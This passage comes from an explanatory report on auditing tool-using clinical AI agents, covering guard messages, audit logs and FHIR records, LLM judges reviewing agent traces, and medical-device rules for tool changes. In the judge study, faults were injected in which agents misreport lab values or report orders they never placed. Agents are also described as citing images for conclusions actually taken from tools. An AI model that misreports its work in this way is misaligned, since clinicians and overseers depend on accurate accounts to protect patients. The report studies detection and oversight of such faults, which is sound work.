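In another set of tasks, the agent had to read data from an outside source and then act according to a rule. MedGuard raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 519 to 726 of 732 cases with faults, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 481 to 297. Qwen3.5-9B also did worse with MedGuard when there were no faults, dropping from 125 to 69 successes out of 138.

The traces point to the guard's error messages. When Qwen3.5 sent an invalid search, the server's reply explained what was wrong with it. MedGuard replaced this explanation with a general statement that verification had failed. A hypothetical example shows the difference:

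```
Server:    Invalid date "last week". Use the form YYYY-MM-DD.
MedGuard:  Verification failed.
```

The agent could have corrected the date if it had received the server's error message. It received MedGuard's warning instead, repeated invalid requests and never made the required entry. This pattern appeared in all 56 fault-free cases that Qwen3.5 had solved before and now failed, and in all 234 newly failed cases with faults. The obvious fix is to pass on the original error along with the warning, but the team did not test this.

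Qwen3.5's unsafe states fell from 12 to zero in these tasks, but the agent also left far more of its work undone. A hospital that tracked only harmful changes would have recorded an improvement.

#### A promise to check

A guard's messages can also change a stronger model's behaviour. In Li's experiment, the guard sent a message saying that it would verify the outcome before allowing an identical retry. When a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 12% of cases without the guard and 3% with it. The guard's search could not detect a request in progress either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends that a guard either attach keys without telling the model, or tell it that the outcome is unknown without saying that the guard will check.

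## What must be recorded so that a recommendation can be checked later?

An investigator needs to know which tool and version the agent called, with which inputs, what the tool returned and how the reply changed the answer. A trace of what the agent received covers only part of this. The tool's original reply is often the hardest part to recover, because an outside service may answer the same call differently a few months later. Automatic reviewers need these replies too. In a November 2026 study, language models that judged an agent by its final answer alone could not distinguish faulty work from correct work.

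### From the investigator's questions to the fields

In the case of the woman harmed by clarithromycin, the trace shows no interactions, although the same call returned a severe warning four months later. The cause could be the database, the wrapper or an edited log, and which one it was matters for other patients. A missing database entry affects everyone who took this pair of drugs, whereas a wrapper that reads only one page can miss any interaction listed on later pages.

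| The investigator's question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Which tools could the agent have used? | A copy of the tool registry at that moment (a snapshot) |
| What information did the agent have about this tool? | The descriptor, or a hash that identifies a stored copy |
| Which model acted, and on what instructions? | Model version, prompt version and settings |
| Which software and data produced the reply? | Versions of the tool and wrapper, and the date of the data |
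| What did the agent ask? | The exact inputs, and the request the wrapper sent |
| What did the tool return? | The raw reply, before the wrapper reshaped it |
| What did the agent receive? | The reply as the wrapper passed it on |
| What did the physician read and do? | The final answer, and whether the physician followed, changed or rejected it |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether two copies match. But nobody can rebuild the text from its hash, so the hospital also has to keep one copy of each descriptor.

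A matching descriptor hash does not prove that a tool behaved the same way. The updated kidney calculator, for instance, kept its old descriptor. A version number would reveal the change. If the vendor supplies none, the hospital could send the tool the same test call every morning and save the reply. A jump in a test patient's result from 48.2 to 56.7 would then show when the change took effect.

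The registry snapshot helps explain calls that the agent did not make. If an agent searched drug labels instead of using the interaction checker, an investigator can use the snapshot to find out whether the checker was missing from the list that day or available but not used.

The log should record both the physician's action, which shows whether a mistake reached the patient, and the reason for that action. Zheng, Chua and colleagues, in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, distinguish a justified override from an agent failure. In a justified override, a clinician departs from a flexible guideline, gives a reason and signs for it. An agent failure is either a breach of a firm rule that the software should have enforced or an override that lacks a reason or an authorised signer. If the log contains only the final order, an investigator may not be able to tell which occurred.

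### A filled-in record

This is what a constructed record of the clarithromycin call could look like:

```
time:             2 March 2026, 14:05:11
user:             physician 0417
patient:          88213
model:            example-model, version 2026-01
prompt:           version 31
registry:         snapshot 112 (14 tools)
tool:             check_drug_interactions, version 5.0
descriptor hash:  9f2c61...
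wrapper:          version 2.3
database:         release 2026.1, data to 31 January 2026
agent's input:    proposed_drug: clarithromycin
                  current_drugs: simvastatin, lisinopril
request sent:     interactions of clarithromycin, page 1
raw reply:        status ok; entries 1 to 50; total 180; next_page 2
                  (full text in file 71be04...)
reply to agent:   status ok; interactions: []
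final answer:     "No interactions found."
clinician:        prescribed clarithromycin at 14:09
previous record:  hash c3d8a7...
```

Comparing the raw reply with the reply the agent received shows that the wrapper ignored the remaining pages. The first 50 entries alone don't show whether release 2026.1 listed simvastatin, so the investigator can then ask the database company.

The record also helps the hospital find other patients who may have been affected. The hospital can search for every call that used version 2.3 of the wrapper and had a further page in the raw reply. British practices could not trace past errors this precisely after the QRISK2 fault.

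When an agent has used several tools, it is harder to tell how each tool's reply changed the answer. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since agents that accepted a false image finding almost never mentioned that they had changed their conclusions. A better test is to give the same model the same context with a corrected reply and see whether the answer changes. The hospital would have to repeat this test several times because the model's output varies. It would also need the full context and access to the old model, which the company may have withdrawn by then.

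The last line of each record holds the hash of the record before it, so editing an old record breaks its link to the next and can be detected. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute the later hashes, so Zheng and colleagues propose signed checkpoints that record the log's state at certain times. Their paper sets out a vision and does not describe a working system.

### Why the raw reply has to be stored

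HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, part of the main health-data standard, says that the log of a patient-record search should contain the request but not the results. Storing the results would duplicate sensitive information already in the system, and an auditor can retrieve them by repeating the search.

This is reasonable for a hospital's own record system, though a later search may include new or corrected results. It does not work for a tool that another company hosts. The company can update its database or software at any time, and the hospital usually has no access to the old version, so a reply from March that nobody saved may no longer exist in July. A fixed version number is not enough either, because some tools in the ProbeID study changed their replies without changing version.

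A log with full inputs and replies poses a substantial privacy risk because it becomes a second patient record, with diagnoses, medicines and test results. HL7's draft of the next FHIR release describes audit records as very sensitive and calls for tight control of access. A hospital can limit the exposure by keeping the replies in a separate, more restricted store and putting only their hashes in the main log. Some replies contain no patient data. For example, the list of clarithromycin's interactions is the same for everyone, so the hospital can save it once for each database release, if the licence allows copying.

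Text logs need little storage. A hospital running 1,000 agent tasks a day, with 27 tool calls each (the average in PhysicianBench), would log 540 megabytes a day, assuming 20 kilobytes per reply. That is about 200 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Images need much more, since 100 CT scans a day at 300 megabytes each would add about 11 terabytes a year. It makes more sense to log each scan's identifier and hash and leave the scan in the hospital's image archive, provided the archive keeps it long enough.

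### What FHIR's audit resources cover

FHIR has two resources for this purpose. An AuditEvent records what happened, who did it, when and to which data. A Provenance resource describes how an entry in the patient's record came to exist. In both, "agent" means any person, organisation, device or program that took part, so a physician is an "agent" too.

When the AI agent in the example fetches the medication list, the record system could create an AuditEvent listing the physician, the software, the patient, the time and the outcome. It would also include the complete search request in its original form, because tidying the request could hide an attempt at misuse.

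HL7 expects both the program that sends a request and the server that answers it to log the event, so a missing or contradictory entry can reveal a problem. The same comparison would be useful for tool calls. If the agent's log contains a call that the tool server's log lacks, someone should find out why. HL7 also counts configuration changes and software installations as events to record, so a hospital could log every edit to its tool registry this way.

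When the agent drafts an order, HL7's *Resource Provenance* describes a record that links the order to the data behind it and to everyone involved, including the person on whose behalf the software acted. The record can also hold a digital signature. If a physician later asks where a dose came from, the record should lead back to the laboratory result.

Both resources leave gaps for agents that use tools:

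- **Agent-specific fields.** Neither has a dedicated field for a registry snapshot, a descriptor hash, a prompt version or the wrapper's changes. A hospital can add such details to an AuditEvent as pairs of names and values, but without agreed names, another hospital's software may not be able to interpret them.
- **Versions.** If an auditor must be able to distinguish versions of an item, the Provenance record has to state the version. But HL7 does not require every system to keep versions in the first place.
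- **Answers that change nothing in the record.** A Provenance record must refer to at least one item that somebody created or changed. The false reassurance about clarithromycin would have none unless the hospital saved the answer, for instance as a document.

The draft of the next FHIR release states that AuditEvent should enhance other audit logs, not replace them. A hospital would therefore need a separate log for its agents, with identifiers that link it to the FHIR records.

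HL7 is also developing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, that explains how to tag data that AI has produced or influenced so that later users can recognise it. The guide's "AI Provenance" record covers the model, the input data and the output, and the working version links the output to the prompt. A physician could then see that an AI system had written a note. For an agent, the record would also have to cover each tool call between the prompt and the output.

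### Three designs and how far their developers tested them

Several teams have designed systems with built-in audit logs, and *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most tested. It answers research questions about large patient databases, such as how many patients take a certain drug. Its logging software is separate from the agents, so developers can add a new agent without writing new logging code. The log covers every step from the question to the answer and links each trace to the exact prompt version. The tools run on MCP servers, which check database queries against fixed rules before running them.

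The team tested FastOMOP on 2,047 questions from three datasets. It answered 84% correctly on American hospital data, 86.5% on data from an English hospital trust and 94% on synthetic data. Accuracy fell to 40% when a question combined three or more medical concepts. FastOMOP also blocked all 20 harmful requests, such as one to delete the table of patients, and declined all 20 questions that the database could not answer. But a perfect score on only 20 requests is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

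None of these tests measured the audit trail. For example, Moeller-Grell and colleagues did not introduce a fault and ask an investigator to find its cause from the trace.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed log. It records the user, the versions of "skills" and rules, the outputs, any safety checks that fired, the clinician's actions and later outcomes. Each skill is listed in a registry and combines a tool with its intended use, its limits, the evidence for it and the rules for human review. Changing a skill's model, prompt, knowledge base or rules creates a new version, and before its release staff can identify which other skills depend on that skill.

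The log contains hashes of the input data. An investigator can use these to confirm that a saved copy is the original, but cannot recover what the agent sent if the hospital has no copy. A plain hash also does not fully protect privacy, because someone could discover a patient's age and weight by hashing every plausible combination until one matched.

The Clinical Harness is a specification, with no code or data. Xu and colleagues propose a sensible test, which they call silent deployment. The system would run alongside normal care without influencing it, while the team checked how often it disagreed with clinicians and whether the audit records were complete. The same method would suit the other designs.

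The third design, by three employees of the company Instil-IT, is a platform for a whole hospital. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026) describes a separate "compliance logging agent" that records the user's role, the purpose of each request, the legal jurisdiction and the agents involved. These fields help to establish whether someone was allowed to use the data, but they are much less useful for finding out why a recommendation was wrong, because that requires the inputs and replies.

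Dhar and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on data from 5,000 synthetic patients. The prototype used a conventional statistical model for triage, not a language model, and kept its log in working memory, so the log would normally be lost when the program stopped. The paper recommends permanent storage for real use. The prototype shows that the parts can work together, but it provides little evidence about logging for language-model agents.

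### Can language models review the logs?

A busy hospital could produce far more traces than its staff can read, so developers often use a second language model to judge an agent's work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how well such judges work and what information they need.

The study used MedAgentBench, the simulated record system behind MedToolFault, with 15 extra medication tasks. Ghafouri collected 193 correct trajectories, meaning complete sequences of tool calls, replies and answers. Two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, produced 137 of them, and the other 56 followed scripts. Ghafouri then made 416 altered copies, each with one fault. One type of fault leaves out the check of a patient's magnesium or potassium that the agent should make before ordering a supplement, but keeps the same order and final answer.

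Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the correct and faulty versions of each trajectory separately. The main measure is the percentage of faulty versions a judge flagged minus the percentage of correct versions it flagged. A judge that flags 90% of the faulty versions and 10% of the correct ones scores 80 points. A judge that flags everything catches every fault but scores zero, because it also flags every correct version.

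#### Tool replies made the biggest difference

The table shows the average results when the judges had instructions to examine each step.

| What the judges saw | Score when the fault left the answer unchanged | Score when the fault changed the answer | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Plus replies from the record | 81 | 68 | 7% |
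| Plus the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The first result was unavoidable for faults that left the answer unchanged. The judges received identical text for the correct and faulty versions, so their verdicts could differ only by chance. But the judges did no better when the answer had changed. If an agent reports a potassium of 4.1 when the record contains 3.1, the answer looks normal, and a judge without the record has nothing to compare it with.

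The replies raised the overall score by 39 points compared with tool calls alone. For misreported values like the potassium result, the gain was 64 points.

Giving an automatic judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 18 points. The reasoning may have made the wrong values seem more credible. A hospital could therefore store the reasoning for human investigators but not give it to an automatic judge.

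Judges sometimes declared a trajectory safe even though their own explanations noted that the reported value contradicted the record. This happened in nine of the 40 wrong "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose models missed none.

#### Combining judges with fixed rules

Ghafouri also compared the judges with two automatic methods. One was the benchmark's own grader, which has the correct answers. The other was a checker with fixed rules, such as "the agent must retrieve the laboratory result before placing the order". The table shows how many faults each method detected. The judges had the full trajectory, and a fault counted as detected by the judges if most of them flagged it.

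| Fault | Cases | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Agent reports an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
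| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **All faults** | **416** | **91%** | **71%** | **87%** |

The grader passed all 38 trajectories with a skipped laboratory check because it checked the final order, which was correct. It also passed runs with missing checks when no faults had been deliberately introduced. Of 587 ordinary agent runs that the grader accepted, the checker flagged nine, in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that justified this decision. With another patient, the same omission could leave a dangerous deficiency untreated.

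The checker and the judges' majority vote together detected 97% of the faults. This figure is more relevant to a hospital than the grader's 91%, because the grader needs an answer key and live care has none. The checker and judges complement each other because the checker catches every missing step that its rules cover, and the judges can recognise wrong codes that no rule covers. Adding more judges helped much less, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All six together scored about 85 points, compared with 81 for the best single judge.

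The 97% may not carry over to routine use. Ghafouri selected only trajectories that had already passed the checker, so the study cannot show how often the checker would flag correct work. Each faulty trajectory contained one deliberate error in a short task, and no clinician reviewed how harmful the errors would be. The study did not test the strongest commercial models, which might do better.

False alarms become a serious problem when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of trajectories contained a fault, only 25% of the warnings from the best judge would be correct. At 5%, the figure would be 63%. If three out of four warnings are false, staff may soon stop reading them, as physicians do with drug alerts.

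All the faults in the study were mistakes by the agent, and the replies from the record were correct. A judge that compares an agent's answer with a tool's reply can't detect an error in the reply itself. In the clarithromycin example, the agent's answer matches the empty list it received, and the problem is visible only in the raw reply. A simple rule that compares the number of entries received with the stated total would catch it, but only if the hospital had saved that reply.

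## What do medical-device and AI rules require when a tool changes?

The requirements depend on what the tool does, who changes it and whether the change could affect patients. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom supervise products that have a named manufacturer. Their main rules have no separate category for an agent whose tools a hospital can add or replace, so they fit a retrained image model fairly well but are a poor fit for a new entry in an agent's tool registry.

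### United States: which tools count as devices?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's nonbinding interpretation of those criteria.

| To be exempt, the software must | Consequence for an agent's tools |
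|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings | An image model is always a device |
| Work from medical information | Prescriptions, single laboratory results and a radiologist's report all qualify |
| Support a health professional's judgement without replacing it | A list of treatment options qualifies, but advice to patients does not |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | The physician needs the sources, the inputs and enough time to check them |

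The FDA lists interaction checkers among its examples of exempt software, provided they use current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. It also recommends displaying the source prominently and telling the physician when an input is missing or corrupted. A tool that returns an empty list after reading only one page of four would not meet this recommendation.

A calculator that returns a single risk score does not meet the third criterion, so it is formally a device. But if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy covers a general prediction of future heart attacks, but not the agency's example of a prediction for the next 24 hours, because the physician would have too little time to check it.

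This policy was new in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions without a clear legal basis.

At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using language models may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The official did not address agents that choose their own tools, for which this test may be hard to meet. In the audit with falsified image findings, agents cited the image for conclusions they had taken from a tool, so a physician reading the rationale would have reviewed the wrong basis.

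An agent can also combine exempt and regulated functions. If it sends an X-ray to an authorised image model and reads the written result, the FDA may treat that result as ordinary medical information. But if the agent's own language model examines the X-ray, that function is a device.

#### Changes authorised in advance

The manufacturer of an authorised device normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change described in a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer includes in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the planned changes together with the device, the manufacturer can make them without another application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

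The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it recommends three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A much shortened, constructed plan for a pneumonia detector could look like this:

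```
planned change:   retrain the detector on new chest X-rays
test data:        2,000 X-rays from five hospitals, none used in training
must achieve:     sensitivity of at least 92%, specificity of at least 88%
main risk:        more missed cases on bedside X-rays
protection:       apply the same limits to bedside X-rays separately
if it fails:      keep the old version
notice to users:  new version number and performance figures
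```

Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia cases the detector finds, and specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it correctly clears.

In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's change plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on similar data can qualify, and so can adding support for a new scanner or operating system, but the device must keep its intended use. A plan to "add useful tools as they become available" would almost certainly be too vague. A plan to accept new versions of one named tool, with a fixed test for each version, is more likely to be accepted.

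Updates may be automatic and may differ between hospitals if the plan specifies which local conditions justify the difference. Manufacturers should use the device's labelling to tell users that a plan exists and what has changed. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from the plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product.

#### What US hospitals must log

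HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. This requirement, known as audit controls, is meant for security and does not ensure that anyone can reconstruct how an agent reached a recommendation. The long-standing rule does not specify which details to record, so a hospital could record who opened a patient's chart but not which version of a calculator the agent used. The US health department proposed more detailed security requirements in January 2025.

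### European Union: two sets of rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the broad US exemption. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the earlier device law, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. An interaction checker that is exempt in the US can therefore be regulated as a medical device in the EU.

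Under the current regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The manufacturer must assess every later change and inform the notified body of substantial ones. For some higher-risk devices, the manufacturer needs approval before making a change that could affect safety or performance.

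Under the regulation's rules on device identifiers, software needs a new identifier if a new algorithm or database structure alters the device's performance, its safety or the interpretation of data. A bug fix or security patch normally requires only a new version number. The rules do not specify what applies when only the database's contents change.

"Significant change" has a narrower legal meaning for devices certified under the old directives. Some of these devices may stay on sale for a transitional period, which for much software lasts until the end of 2028. If the manufacturer significantly changes a device's design or intended purpose, this permission ends and the device needs certification under the current regulation.

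#### The AI Act's duties and new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based devices that a notified body must assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the main high-risk duties now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date is 2 December 2027.

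| Duty | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people to supervise it |
| Changes | Repeat the conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification | Follow the instructions for use and report risks |

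Six months is a short time to keep logs that a medical investigation might need. If a patient's harm from a March prescription is discovered in October, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period might have deleted them, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the manufacturer did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes planned in that assessment therefore don't count, much like those covered by the FDA's predetermined change control plans. A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, so replacing an important tool could bring an older agent under the Act.

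These duties may still change. The new Article 2(13), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows several AI Act duties to be limited where device law gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. It covers the manufacturer's logging duties but not the hospital's, which are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise the device rules and change how the AI Act lists them. Moving devices to the Act's second list of products would free them from most of its directly applicable high-risk duties. The July amendment did this for machinery but not for medical devices.

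### United Kingdom: device law and NHS safety standards

In Great Britain, the MHRA enforces device regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU directives. Much decision-support software falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must report substantial changes to an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

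In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and maintained throughout the product's life. The principles are not law and do not exempt a manufacturer from existing duties. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

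For a hospital in England, two NHS standards are more directly useful. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. They cover software that can affect care even if it is not a medical device. In their 2018 versions, both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. They also require a new risk assessment when someone modifies or updates the system.

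This makes the NHS standards the best fit for an editable registry. If a hospital adds a second interaction checker, its safety officer has to consider what could go wrong, such as the two checkers disagreeing. But the standards largely leave it to the organisation to decide how to test the change and how thoroughly.

### Three changes under these rules

#### A routine update to an interaction database

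Suppose a supplier adds 40 interactions and corrects ten old ones, without changing the software.

In the United States, the supplier of an exempt checker does not have to file a submission with the FDA or notify it of a change. The FDA expects exempt tools to stay up to date, so leaving the checker's data unchanged may be harder to justify than updating them. If the checker is part of a regulated device, the manufacturer must assess and document the change under its quality system.

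In the EU, a checker that uses patient data is probably a medical device. Its manufacturer has to assess and record each update but does not normally need to notify anyone of new entries that follow an established process. In England, the manufacturer and the hospital each assess the risk, and they can reasonably use a standard procedure for monthly updates.

The rules do not clearly define when a change to a tool's contents becomes a change to its function. When Samsung Medical Center replaced its drug database, alerts about drugs that were unsafe given a patient's disease disappeared. A supplier could cause the same loss through an ordinary data release. Losing these alerts should count as a substantial change because physicians may rely on them, but no rule sets a numerical threshold.

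#### A new version of a calculator

For example, the updated kidney calculator assumes that a patient is male if the agent omits the sex, which can lead to an overdose of rivaroxaban.

In the United States, the calculator could fall under the FDA's policy of not enforcing device rules. The new version would then reach patients without a submission, and the supplier would have no enforced duty to test it. If the device rules did apply, the possible overdose would be a strong reason to require a new submission. A supplier that noticed only the one-line code change might miss this.

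Under EU law, the manufacturer should treat the new default as a change to the algorithm that affects the results. The device would need a new identifier, and the manufacturer should inform the notified body. In England, the supplier should record the new hazard and inform its customers, and each hospital should then assess its own use. A hospital where every call to the tool includes the patient's sex faces little risk from the new default.

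All these duties depend on someone telling the hospital about the new version, which may not happen if another company hosts the calculator. From August 2028, the AI Act will require the manufacturer of a high-risk device and its tool suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are generally exempt, so a hospital that relies on one may have to check for changes itself.

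#### A replaced image model

In the United States, the original manufacturer can retrain its image model without a new submission if the change follows an authorised plan. The manufacturer documents the tests and updates the labelling. Without such a plan, it will probably need a new submission.

If the agent switches to another company's model, that model needs its own authorisation, because one manufacturer's plan cannot cover another's product. If the agent is itself a device, its manufacturer must also assess how the switch affects the agent as a whole.

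In the EU, the replacement would very probably count as a substantial change, and the manufacturer should involve the notified body before releasing it. From August 2028, the change may also need a new assessment under the AI Act. In Great Britain, the manufacturer must follow the device rules, and an English hospital must also update its safety case.

The hardest problem is regulating the tool and the agent in combination. As in the earlier example with 100 X-rays, a supplier could improve its tool, pass every test in its plan and still make the agent worse. If the agent only reads the tools' written results, its manufacturer might argue that it is exempt from medical-device rules in the United States. If it were exempt, no regulator would require anyone to test the two together.

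### Who is responsible, and what if the hospital adds the tool?

The supplier is responsible for the tool and for describing it accurately. The orchestrator's manufacturer is responsible for how the agent chooses tools, passes inputs to them and uses their outputs. The hospital is responsible for the local set-up, staff training and supervision, and for reporting harm. In the United States, for example, a hospital must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused a death.

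These roles can shift when a hospital edits the registry. Suppose the hospital buys an agent that summarises notes, then connects it to a dosing calculator. The agent now recommends treatment, which the manufacturer never intended or tested. Under EU device law, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's duties, and the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. The hospital could then have to assess and document the new combination as though it had built the product.

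Following the manufacturer's instructions to add a tool it already supports is much less likely to have this effect. EU law also makes an exception for devices that a hospital builds and uses itself, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Under the NHS standards, a hospital that writes its own wrapper is both a manufacturer and a user, so both standards apply. US rules are less clear about hospitals that adapt software solely for their own patients.

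Regulatory duties also do not determine who pays when a patient is harmed. Prictor analyses this under Australian law, using the case of a patient who dies after a faulty alert leads a clinician to prescribe a second beta blocker. A court would probably find the clinician negligent, because decision support leaves the final judgement to a person. Suing the developer would be harder, because the family would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The analysis leaves out the hospital's liability, which would matter greatly if the hospital had chosen the tool.

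This seems harsh on a clinician using an agent, who can check a drug label but cannot see that a wrapper read only the first page of a reply. A new EU product liability directive should make some claims against companies easier. It treats software as a product, covers faulty components and can hold a company liable for defects that its updates introduce. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

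### Approve each configuration, or the process of change?

One option is to approve a fixed configuration, meaning one model with an exact set of tools and versions. The main argument for this is that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Xu and colleagues note that two tools validated separately may assume different patient groups, time periods or definitions. They argue that any combination needs its own compatibility checks and evidence. The experiments with MCP servers support this argument, since adding a working tool lowered the scores of strong models.

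However, fixed approval quickly becomes impractical. A registry with 14 tools, each available in two versions, has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible configurations. If every drug-data update needed approval, patients would wait longer for new warnings. A hospital also cannot freeze a tool that another company hosts and changes without notice.

A regulator can instead approve in advance which tools may change, what tests each change must pass and when to return to the old version. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work this way, and they let safety updates through quickly. But the manufacturer runs the tests, and the regulator can judge only the risks that the plan anticipates. The FDA considers most changes to a device's intended use too difficult to assess in advance.

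The FDA has a safeguard against many small changes adding up unnoticed. Manufacturers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated version.

Using both approaches would make sense for clinical agents. An approved process suits frequent, limited changes such as new entries in an interaction database. A new type of tool, a different image model or permission to write orders should require approval of the whole configuration. In either case, the manufacturer should have to test the complete agent, not only the tool that changed.
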